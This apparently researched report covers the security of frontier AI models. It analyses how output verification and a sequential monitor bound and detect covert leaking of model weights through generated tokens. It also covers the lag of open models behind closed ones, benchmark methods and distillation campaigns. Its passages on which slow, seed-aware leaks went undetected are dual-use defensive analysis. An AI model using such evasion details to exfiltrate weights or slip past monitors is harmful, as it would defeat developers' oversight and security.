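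This score alone was not enough, because about 0.1% of the tokens from an honest Qwen model received the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues added a second check, the token's rank in the model's original scores before any randomness. A token with a plausible score counts as safe. One with an implausible score counts as suspicious if it was among the model's top few choices, and as dangerous if it was not.

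### How much could still leak

Rinberg and colleagues did not try to guess how a thief would encode the weights. They calculated the most that any code could carry. If the check would accept any of $|A_t|$ tokens at position *t*, the choice among them can convey at most $\log_2|A_t|$ bits, so the limit for a whole answer is:

$$\text{leak}\le\sum_t\log_2|A_t|$$

A position conveys one bit if it has two plausible tokens and nothing if it has only one. A free choice from the entire vocabulary would convey about 16 bits. In the experiments, about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token. If each of those had exactly two, the average would be 0.02 bits per token, roughly a thousandth of what a free choice would convey. The full calculation also includes the suspicious tokens, which can convey up to three bits each when the cutoff is the model's top eight choices.

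The experiments used 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited the information that could leak to less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long.

The false-positive rate is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 10⁻², or 1%, in their abstract, but as 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01%, in their introduction. The difference matters because the rate applies to single tokens. If errors were independent, a rate of 1% would flag at least one token in over 99% of honest 500-token answers, while a rate of 0.01% would do so in about 5%.

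### How long copying would take

The time needed to copy a file is its size *S* divided by the rate at which stolen data can leave. That rate is the permitted outbound traffic *R* times the fraction *f* of it that can carry hidden data:

$$t=\frac{S}{f\,R}$$

Rinberg and colleagues consider a provider with a 1-terabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day. (They write "Gb", which normally means gigabits, but their result is correct only for gigabytes.) If all the traffic could carry stolen data, copying the model would take one day. Under the 0.5% bound, only 5 gigabytes a day could get out, so copying would take 200 days. The other rows of the table repeat the calculation for a smaller and a larger provider.

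| Outbound traffic per day | Time to copy 1 TB with no check | Time under the 0.5% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | 10 days | 2,000 days |
| 1,000 GB | 1 day | 200 days |
| 10,000 GB | 2.4 hours | 20 days |

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of leak. A fast leak is over before anyone can intervene, for instance because thousands of servers each send out a small part of the file. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives a response team time to notice and act. A slow one takes months or years, and by then the stolen model may be obsolete. In their example, the check turns a leak that is close to the fast kind into a slow one. For a provider with ten times the traffic, the check only extends the leak to 20 days. If *R* is the total for all servers, the number of servers doesn't change the result, so a developer needs a limit on its combined outbound traffic as well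 as on each machine.

The 200 days are the time a thief would need to steal the model while staying within what the check accepts, not the time it takes to catch the thief. The delay helps only if the model loses its value in the meantime or something else exposes the thief. It also doesn't protect small secrets, such as a customer's private prompts, which a thief could extract quickly even at a very low rate.

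The bound also holds only if the developer keeps the trusted machine out of the thief's reach and prevents anyone from altering the logs or sending an answer that bypasses them. The thief must also be unable to choose the seeds or predict which answers the machine will check. The bound covers only data that leaves through the answers, so the scheme doesn't protect against a stolen disk or an upload from an employee's laptop. The trusted machine is at least easier to defend than the main servers, because no customers are waiting on it and it can run simple, slow code in isolation.

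Checking a small sample of messages can be enough to find hidden data. If a fraction *p* of messages carry it, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one is $1-(1-p)^n$. With *p* at 1%, a sample of 460 messages gives a 99% chance. A sample of 12,460 gives the same chance of including at least 100 such messages, and is still a tiny part of a large provider's traffic. The check must also be able to distinguish the sampled messages that carry hidden data from honest ones.

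### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues left each provider to decide how many odd tokens should trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that this decision largely determines whether the defence is usable. They replayed honest answers from four open-weight models. Only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens failed to match, but 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one mismatch.

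They then tried the most obvious rule, an alarm at the first dangerous token. Within 250 answers, it went off on at least 98% of the honest streams of traffic for every model. Those 250 answers contained between about 50,000 and 110,000 tokens, so even a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token would produce about five to eleven false alarms.

Their alternative accumulates evidence over many answers. The developer first collects honest answers while it still trusts the server, and measures how often one contains a mismatch at a point where the prescribed token had a clear lead. Rounding seldom explains such a mismatch. Monitoring then starts with an evidence score *M* of 1, which changes after each answer *j*:

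$$M_j=M_{j-1}\times\bigl(1+\lambda(A_j-q)\bigr)$$

$A_j$ is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious upper estimate of the honest rate, and λ is a weight that depends only on earlier answers. Suppose *q* is 10% and λ is 5. An answer with a clear mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If honest traffic produces mismatches at that 10% rate, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. If a leak makes clear mismatches more common, the score can grow very fast. Four mismatches in a row would raise it from 1 to 915.

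The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. Under a theorem called Ville's inequality, a score of this kind, which starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average, has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring continues. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for bad luck in measuring the honest rate, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. The actual monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a clear lead.

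In tests, the monitor never raised an alarm on honest traffic. When the simulated attacker did not know the seeds, the monitor detected every leak on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. The obvious rule missed all of these leaks.

An attacker who knew the seeds and leaked more slowly was much harder to catch. On two of the models, the monitor detected at most 1.7% of these leaks within 250 answers. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, and their honest mismatch rates were three to four times those of the other two. Having tested only four models, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues do not claim that the design is the cause.

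The leaks that went undetected on those two models carried less than 0.05 bits per token, about 0.3% of the 16 bits in a free choice. At that rate, copying the terabyte in the earlier example would take most of a year. The test also covered only 250 answers, while a theft would need many millions. A longer test might catch more leaks, as long as they pushed the mismatch rate above the honest estimate. That estimate came from only 125 answers per model, and a larger sample would leave the attacker less room to hide a leak.

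The 1% guarantee holds only while traffic stays like the traffic on which the developer measured the rate of honest mismatches. New serving software or a change in what customers ask could make those mismatches more common, and the developer would then have to measure again. Rinberg and colleagues point out that their check will also flag software bugs. They count this as a benefit, since providers want to find bugs, but it makes an alarm weaker evidence of theft than the mathematics of rounding would suggest. They recommend responding in steps, by slowing the affected user's traffic or isolating the machine while people investigate.

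### Mythos Preview and access without theft

None of this would have detected the forum group that got into Mythos Preview in April 2026. As far as anyone has reported, the server was working properly and answered requests from people who weren't authorised to use it.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, relayed Bloomberg's account that the group used one member's access as a contractor and a guess about where the model was located. The group based the guess on information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. According to The Next Web, the group guessed the model's web address.

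Anthropic has confirmed that it is investigating, but it has not confirmed the group's account. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that, as of 22 April, the company had detected no breach beyond its vendor's systems. The claim that the group used the model for two weeks comes from Bloomberg's source. Neither Anthropic's statement nor the press accounts mention stolen weights, and the group would not have needed to steal them, since it used the model where it was already running.

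Anthropic has not said whether it had noticed anything before Bloomberg's report. The group still had access at that point, so Anthropic had either not detected the access or not yet cut it off.

Missing the unauthorised access would be understandable. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, estimated that thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had legitimate access, so a few more users who avoided security work would hardly stand out by the volume or content of their requests. A better indicator would be a mismatch between the account and the model, such as a contractor's login reaching a system the job did not require. Ordinary access records would show this, but only Anthropic and its vendor have them.

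Lindner also thought that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. His only evidence was how easy the access seemed to be. This is a reasonable argument that other intrusions are more likely, but the forum group's success doesn't show that any occurred.

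## DeepSeek R1 and the measured lag of open models

Outsiders don't have access records or traffic logs, so they have to judge from the models that rivals publish. They usually measure the lag, which is how long it takes an open-weight model to reach a capability level after a closed model does. In January 2025 the lag seemed to have almost disappeared.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first models of this kind, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024 and released the full o1 in December. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, R1 reasoned as well as o1, and anyone could download and reuse its weights. The lag was 4.3 months counting from o1-preview, or about six weeks counting from the full o1.

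The reported training cost was at least as surprising. DeepSeek had apparently spent 5.6 million dollars, a small fraction of GPT-4's reported cost, while subject to American export controls on advanced chips. Share prices fell sharply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the market reacted so strongly because DeepSeek was Chinese, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*.

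R1 was much stronger on some tests than on others. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US Commerce Department, later compared several models on the same tests. CAISI reported these percentages of tasks solved:

| Test | R1 (January 2025) | R1 update (May 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
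| GPQA, graduate-level science | 72.6 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 58.3 | 73.3 | 91.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 25.4 | 44.6 | 63.0 |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 16.7 | 35.5 | 73.5 |

R1 was within about two points of a model that OpenAI released more than six months later on general knowledge, but far behind it on software and hacking. CAISI did not include o1, so these results don't show whether R1 matched it.

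People who followed open models closely had less reason to be surprised. R1 was a further-trained version of V3, a general model that DeepSeek had published in December 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives V3 a composite score of 94.1, close to the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The lag had also been close to zero a few months earlier, without a leak. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rates Llama 3.1-405B, whose weights Meta deliberately published in July 2024, as level with the best closed model until o1-mini appeared that September.

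### What the 5.6 million dollars covered

The $5.576 million figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and applies to V3, not R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The main training run took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and the final training stage took 5,000. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes the training that turned V3 into R1.

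*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open model, uses V3's figure as an example of why a single dollar sum is not very informative. At the same hourly price, training Olmo 3's largest version cost 2.75 million dollars, but that excludes the cost of working out the training recipe. To choose one setting for one late stage of training, the developers ran four versions in parallel on 256 chips each for 36 hours. That took nearly 37,000 chip-hours, about seven times what DeepSeek listed for V3's entire final stage.

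A fairer comparison is with the cost of one American training run. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that he also thought DeepSeek's total spending as a company was not very different from that of American AI developers.

### Efficiency, distillation or hidden chips

Amodei argued that DeepSeek V3's cost was on trend. He estimated that the cost of a given capability normally falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have been three to four times cheaper by then. V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet, which he counted as another factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower would have been unremarkable.

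Epoch estimates that training took 2.7 × 10²⁵ calculations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.4 × 10²⁴ for V3, which fits the factor of eight. The extra factor of two is the weak point. A post on Hugging Face, *Anthropic CEO*, objected that Amodei had compared V3 with the improved Sonnet of October 2024 but counted the months from the original. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, supports the objection. Epoch gave the original Sonnet 130.0, V3 132.3 and the improved Sonnet 133.6. If V3 was at least as good as the original, DeepSeek did beat Amodei's trend.

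*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with estimates ranging from no fall to fiftyfold. V3's eightfold fall within a year is well inside that range, so it does not need a hidden cause. V3's budget also looks ordinary next to those of later models. In August 2025 OpenAI published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that had used 4.9 × 10²⁴ calculations and scored 140.8 on a later edition of the index. R1's May update had used 4.0 × 10²⁴ and scored 142.2, Epoch estimates. This is evidence that the budget was sufficient, but it does not show that R1 had no teacher, because OpenAI could have used its own larger models as teachers.

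Distillation was the second explanation. The main evidence against it is R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek made from V3 before R1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, says DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers and the right format, and gave it no examples of reasoning to imitate. If that account is accurate, V3 could learn to reason without copying o1. But the account does not cover how V3 was trained. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1's own training began with thousands of worked examples of reasoning and continued with a larger set of selected answers. DeepSeek could have learned from a rival's model at any of these stages. In 2026 US officials accused it of doing so, which the next section covers.

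The third explanation was that DeepSeek had more chips than it had declared. AI for Less Suffering quotes Amodei on a report, which he said might not be true, that the company had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about a billion dollars. V3's training run used 2,048. Hidden chips aren't needed to explain that run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to a model of V3's design and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. A large undeclared stock would matter more for the earlier experiments, which the published figure leaves out. Investigators could check for such a stock in purchase and shipping records, but not from R1's scores.

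### Putting different tests on one scale

Judging whether a release is surprising requires knowing what the trend predicted. This is difficult because developers and evaluators keep replacing their benchmarks. Once most models score nearly 100% on a benchmark, it no longer separates them, and older models may never have been tested on its replacement.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, handles this by estimating two things at once, the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applied it to AI systems, with a model in place of the student and a task in place of the question. Ho and colleagues use a related method on whole benchmarks, and Epoch uses it, with rescaled numbers, for the ECI:

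$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\bigl(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\bigr)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model *m*, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Suppose one model took only an easy test and scored 73%, and another took only a hard test and scored 50%. Their scores can't be compared directly. But if a third model took both and scored 82% on the easy test and 38% on the hard one, the hard test is estimated to be 2 units more difficult, with both slopes set to 1. The first model is 1 unit above the easy test's difficulty, because σ(1) is 73%. The second is at the hard test's difficulty, because σ(0) is 50%, which puts it 2 units above the easy test's. The second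 model is therefore more capable, despite its lower score.

With real data, a computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with three or fewer results. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so they fixed both using one old benchmark.

CAISI uses the simplest version of the method. It works with individual tasks instead of benchmark averages and gives every task the same slope. On its scale, a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. CAISI's points and ECI points are therefore different units, and both depend on the chosen tests. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, warns that ability in item response theory is defined by the statistical model and is easy to mistake for measured accuracy.

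A single score for general capability also doesn't show specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a software benchmark, and lower on one that used images, than their general capability predicted. A developer that concentrates on coding can therefore seem to make a sudden advance on coding tests while its models' general scores follow the trend.

### From points to months

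On a graph of capability against time, closed and open-weight models form two rising lines. The vertical distance between them is the gap in points. The lag is the horizontal distance, the time between the closed line reaching a given height and the open line reaching it. If both lines are straight and rise at the same rate, the lag is the gap divided by the rate:

$$\text{lag}=\frac{\text{gap in points}}{\text{points per year}}$$

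At 15 ECI points a year, a gap of 5 points equals a lag of 4 months, and an error of 2 points in the gap changes the lag by 1.6 months. Errors of this size are common. The score of OpenAI's o3, for example, rose from 144.2 to 147.3 between two of Epoch's published tables, although the model had not changed.

The lag in months depends on both the gap in points and how fast the best score is rising. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A 5-point gap is about 4 months at the faster rate and 10 months at the slower one. When progress speeds up, open models can therefore fall further behind in points while the lag in months stays the same or shrinks.

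### Three months, four months or eight

Epoch has published two estimates of the lag of open-weight models, one covering January 2023 to October 2025 and one starting in January 2026. CAISI (2026) estimated the lag of one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026. Two smaller analyses are useful for comparison. *How far behind are open models*, by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, measured how long open models took to pass the same score thresholds as closed ones on 17 benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), used an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

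| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, 2023 to October 2025 | Best open-weight model and best model overall | 3.5 months, headlined as 3 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed model | 4 months |
| Epoch, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
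| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Open and closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Open and closed models, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, and GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |

Much of the difference between the four-month and eight-month estimates comes from how each organisation measures the lag. For each day, Epoch finds the last date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better than the best open one. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the repeated fits Epoch runs to measure uncertainty. If Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the 2026 lag would be six months. Dividing the average gap of 8 points by 14 points a year gives nearly seven months.

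The two organisations also roughly agree on how good the open models were. CAISI found that V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5. Epoch gave GPT-5 a score of 150.0 and two other Chinese open models from the same month scores of 149.9 and 151.6. GPT-5 had come out eight months earlier, in August 2025. But OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored no higher, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, did not appear until 18 November. The lag of a model equal to GPT-5 was therefore eight months counted from GPT-5's release, but only about five counted from Gemini 3 Pro's.

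Release timing has the opposite effect. The lag grows by a day every day until the next good open model appears, and Epoch's average includes those waiting periods. CAISI measured V4 Pro within days of its release, when its lag was shortest.

The choice of tests explains the rest of the difference. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found nearly the same on published science and mathematics tests, where V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 or came within about two points of it. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. On abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, which are partly secret, it scored 46%, compared with 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. It also trailed on a cyber test. Tests that a developer has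 never seen are better for measuring general ability, because the developer can't have trained its model on the answers.

CAISI's estimate has its own weaknesses. Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench to check its quality. CAISI is also part of a government department with a stake in the outcome. Its announcement of an earlier DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the report was clear that "American AI dominates". But CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and *How far behind are open models*, from people with no such stake, found a similar lag of eight to ten months on private tests.

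Elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance, is harder to judge. CAISI gave every model the same simple software for carrying out tasks and capped how much text each could process. This keeps the comparison even, but a model that needs more text or different software may score below its potential. CAISI acknowledges that its results on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* noted that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 results were also lower than the official ones, by about six points for both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. CAISI calculates that score differently. The difference lowered the American models' results, so it can't by itself explain V4 Pro's deficit.

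Faulty hosting can also make an open model look worse than it is. Evaluators who want to keep a private test from a Chinese developer often use another company's hosted version of the model, which may contain subtle errors. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro itself and reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA score. The private test results in *How far behind are open models* are more vulnerable to such errors. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of those tests, which would raise closed models' scores and exaggerate the lag.

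Epoch thinks its estimate of the lag is more likely to be too short than too long, because open models do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. The second reason is important for containment because a developer that restricts its strongest model to approved users may leave it with too few public results for an ECI score. The published lag therefore measures how far open models trail the best model that outsiders can test.

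### How soon a break in the trend is visible

One release is not enough to establish a break in the trend, although R1 looked like one. Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method could detect a general acceleration. They simulated hundreds of models with known capabilities, at least doubled the rate of progress at a chosen date, and gave each model scores on a random quarter of the available benchmarks. A program given only the scores then estimated the capabilities and fitted two straight lines that met at the most likely turning point. It reported an acceleration if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

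With moderate noise, the program detected a doubling within two to three months when every model had accelerated. Detection took about four times as long at the highest noise level as at the lowest. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

In simulations without any acceleration, the program still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would therefore have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6, which would raise the probability that progress had accelerated from 10% to 23%. Such an acceleration could also have causes other than theft. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to decide what to investigate further.

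On real data, the program placed a break in spring 2024, when the rate of progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the twofold threshold, so the program would not have reported one of the clearest accelerations on record. The date is also uncertain, because Epoch's trend changes about five months later, in September 2024, with the first reasoning models.

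A leak would be even harder to detect this way. If one developer obtained stolen weights, its next model's score might jump while the rate of progress across the field stayed the same. The evidence would then be one model's score, which is imprecise. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, runs from 148.4 to 159.3, or more than nine months of progress at 14 points a year. Part of that uncertainty affects all models alike and matters less when comparing two of them, but a jump of a few points would still be hard to distinguish from noise.

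### Training for the test

A developer can also produce a jump by training its model on a benchmark's questions, or on many tasks like them. The published scores then rise more than the model's general ability, as does any index made from those scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how large the effect could be. It was two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on the tests CAISI chose. At 14 ECI points a year, that six-month difference equals about 7 points, as much as Epoch's average gap between open and closed models. Training for the tests may explain only part of the difference, because developers can also choose to report the tests on which their models happen to do well.

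Ho and colleagues looked for this effect across the whole field. They split recent benchmarks by whether any major developer had reported a result on them, then estimated every model's capability from each group. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two or three months of progress. Random splits often produced differences almost as large (the average p-value was 0.22), so the gap could be due to chance.

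That result is less reassuring than it may seem. Reporting a score on a test is not the same as training for it, and the analysis combined open and closed models. Google DeepMind, which develops such models, funded the study and supplied two of its authors. *How far behind are open models* compared open and closed models separately and found that the lag was almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones. Its authors suspect that developers of open models either fail to remove test questions from their training data or train for the tests.

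An evaluator who suspects that a jump in a model's scores is false can give the model new, private tasks of the same difficulty. If the improvement came from training for the test, most of it should disappear. If it remains, the model has really improved, but the evaluator still can't tell whether the cause was theft or good research, because a stolen model would also do well on new tasks.

### Why the lag does not reveal its cause

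The lag depends on closed developers as well as open ones, so it can shrink without any change among open developers. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro that November, the best closed score rose little if at all by Epoch's measure, so open models that kept improving at their usual pace would have gained ground. The published lag also shrinks if a closed developer starts withholding its best models. An American company can close the gap in a day by publishing a strong open model, as Meta did with Llama 3.1.

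All three explanations of R1 predict a short lag after o1, so the lag does not help distinguish between them. That requires other evidence, such as chip-hours to test for efficiency, a provider's traffic to test for distillation, and shipping records to test for hidden chips. The same problem arises in the dispute over Kimi K3.

A steady or growing lag doesn't rule out copying either. A developer that distilled every new closed model would always be behind by the time it took to collect the answers, train on them and publish the result. The lag could then stay at several months for years, and every release could be on trend even though all of them were copied. According to *How far behind are open models*, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since, on both public and private tests.

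## Distillation campaigns seen in providers' traffic

The simplest way to distil a closed model is to query it through the provider's service. The provider then has a record of the prompts, accounts and payments, which is much better evidence of distillation than a short lag. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and three US agencies published accusations that draw on such evidence, though outsiders can't inspect the records.

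### Three disclosures

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, was the first detailed account. The company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and Claude's answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so it counts this as a breach of its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

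MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, about four-fifths of the total. They covered programming tasks that Claude does largely on its own and Claude's use of other software as tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million also covered data analysis, operating a computer and interpreting images. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, had only about 150,000, less than 1%. Some of its prompts asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, and a developer can use such grades as rewards when training its own model. Others asked Claude to rewrite politically sensitive questions so that Chinese censors would accept them.

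In June, Anthropic told the US Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The radio station WDEZ reported that Anthropic now accused seven Chinese developers of distillation and called the campaign it linked to Alibaba the largest. Only one of the distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

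OpenAI's disclosure, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, followed on 30 September. Someone had been trying to obtain its models' "protected reasoning", the working that a model produces before it answers and that OpenAI hides from users. The activity began in the first week of July. It peaked on 24 and 25 July with about 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI then found similar prompts from a wider group of over 15,000 users and had shut the campaign down by 28 July, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. These figures count attempts, which OpenAI cautioned did not necessarily succeed.

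The US government made the broadest accusation. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from American models in millions of requests since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the "critical core" of how these companies developed their own models. The White House had made a similar accusation in an April memo, quoted by Lawfare, but without listing the companies and models.

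### How a campaign stands out

A single distillation prompt can look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt, which any business might send, that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. It becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Most customers' requests vary with their needs, but someone building a training set needs many examples of the same kind of task.

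The number of requests per account is often unremarkable. The accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, and the users in OpenAI's two-day peak averaged about four. Investigators therefore have to look for what the accounts have in common. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds two signs from the advisory: similar registration details, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic.

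Other signs concern how heavily somebody uses an account. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists continuous use without idle periods, new subscriptions that reach their limit almost at once, and use out of proportion to the subscription, such as a whole company's traffic on one person's plan. All of these can be innocent. An automated program may run all night, and a company may pay for hundreds of employees with one card. An evaluator running a benchmark also sends thousands of similar prompts on one subject.

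Because nearly all accounts are honest, even an accurate warning sign can flag more honest accounts than dishonest ones. As an invented example, suppose that a provider has 10 million accounts, that 20,000 of them belong to distillation campaigns, and that a warning sign appears in 90% of those and 1% of the rest. The provider would flag 18,000 accounts correctly and 99,800 wrongly, so only 15% of flagged accounts would belong to a campaign. Requiring a second sign with the same accuracy would raise this to 94%, but only if the second sign were independent of the first. Round-the-clock use and heavy use are not independent, since any automated program produces both. Heavy use and a payment card shared with 200 other suspicious accounts are a better pair.

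Other providers' records can also supply evidence, because a developer that wants answers from several models has to send requests to several companies, and each sees only its own share. Anthropic said that in some cases industry partners had observed the same actors on their platforms. The US agencies want providers, cloud companies and resellers to routinely compare network addresses, query volumes and timing. These comparisons are most informative if each company reaches its own conclusion first. Agreement is weaker confirmation if one company went looking for suspects that another had named.

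False alarms could do more harm if providers follow the agencies' advice. According to Help Net Security, the agencies suggest that providers give suspected distillers less detailed reasoning, or switch them to a weaker model, without telling them. SecureWorld points out that rules based on behaviour can flag a large customer or a benchmarking project as a campaign. If a provider quietly downgraded an outside evaluator's account, the evaluator would underestimate the closed model and therefore how far open models trail it. The agencies recommend telling safety researchers and third-party evaluators about such changes, but a provider can do this only if it knows who they are.

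### From accounts to a company

After finding a campaign, a provider still has to establish who ran it. Anthropic said it had attributed each of the three February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, signs from the infrastructure behind the requests, and metadata (the technical information that accompanies a request). It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans.

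If these descriptions are accurate, they are strong evidence that people at the three companies used Claude. An unrelated customer's metadata would rarely match a senior Moonshot employee's profile. The descriptions are weaker evidence that each company collected all those exchanges to train a model, because engineers at AI companies also use AI models as tools. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its own software development. That would still break Anthropic's rules, but it isn't distillation unless MiniMax also trained on the results. Anthropic says the traffic differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus, but without the records, outsiders can't judge how many of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were ordinary engineering work.

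According to Anthropic, the Chinese developers bought access from commercial services that resell Claude and other models to many customers, and one such service controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. An investigator who identifies the reseller still has to work out which requests came from which buyer.

OpenAI was more cautious about attribution. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China's Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* reported that OpenAI could not determine whether all the users belonged to one operation, and linked only a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot. It is unclear how many of the 4,000 users were in that cluster, so it would be wrong to ascribe all 16,000 requests to Moonshot. Some of the earliest activity may have been harmless. Tom's Hardware reports that independent security researchers tested related weaknesses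 in OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's services in early July, about when OpenAI first saw suspicious requests, and then told the companies their findings.

The agencies' claim that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns has weaker support than the claims about companies. SecureWorld notes that the advisory contains no direct evidence of state direction and presents the government's awareness as an inference.

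### How much data the campaigns collected

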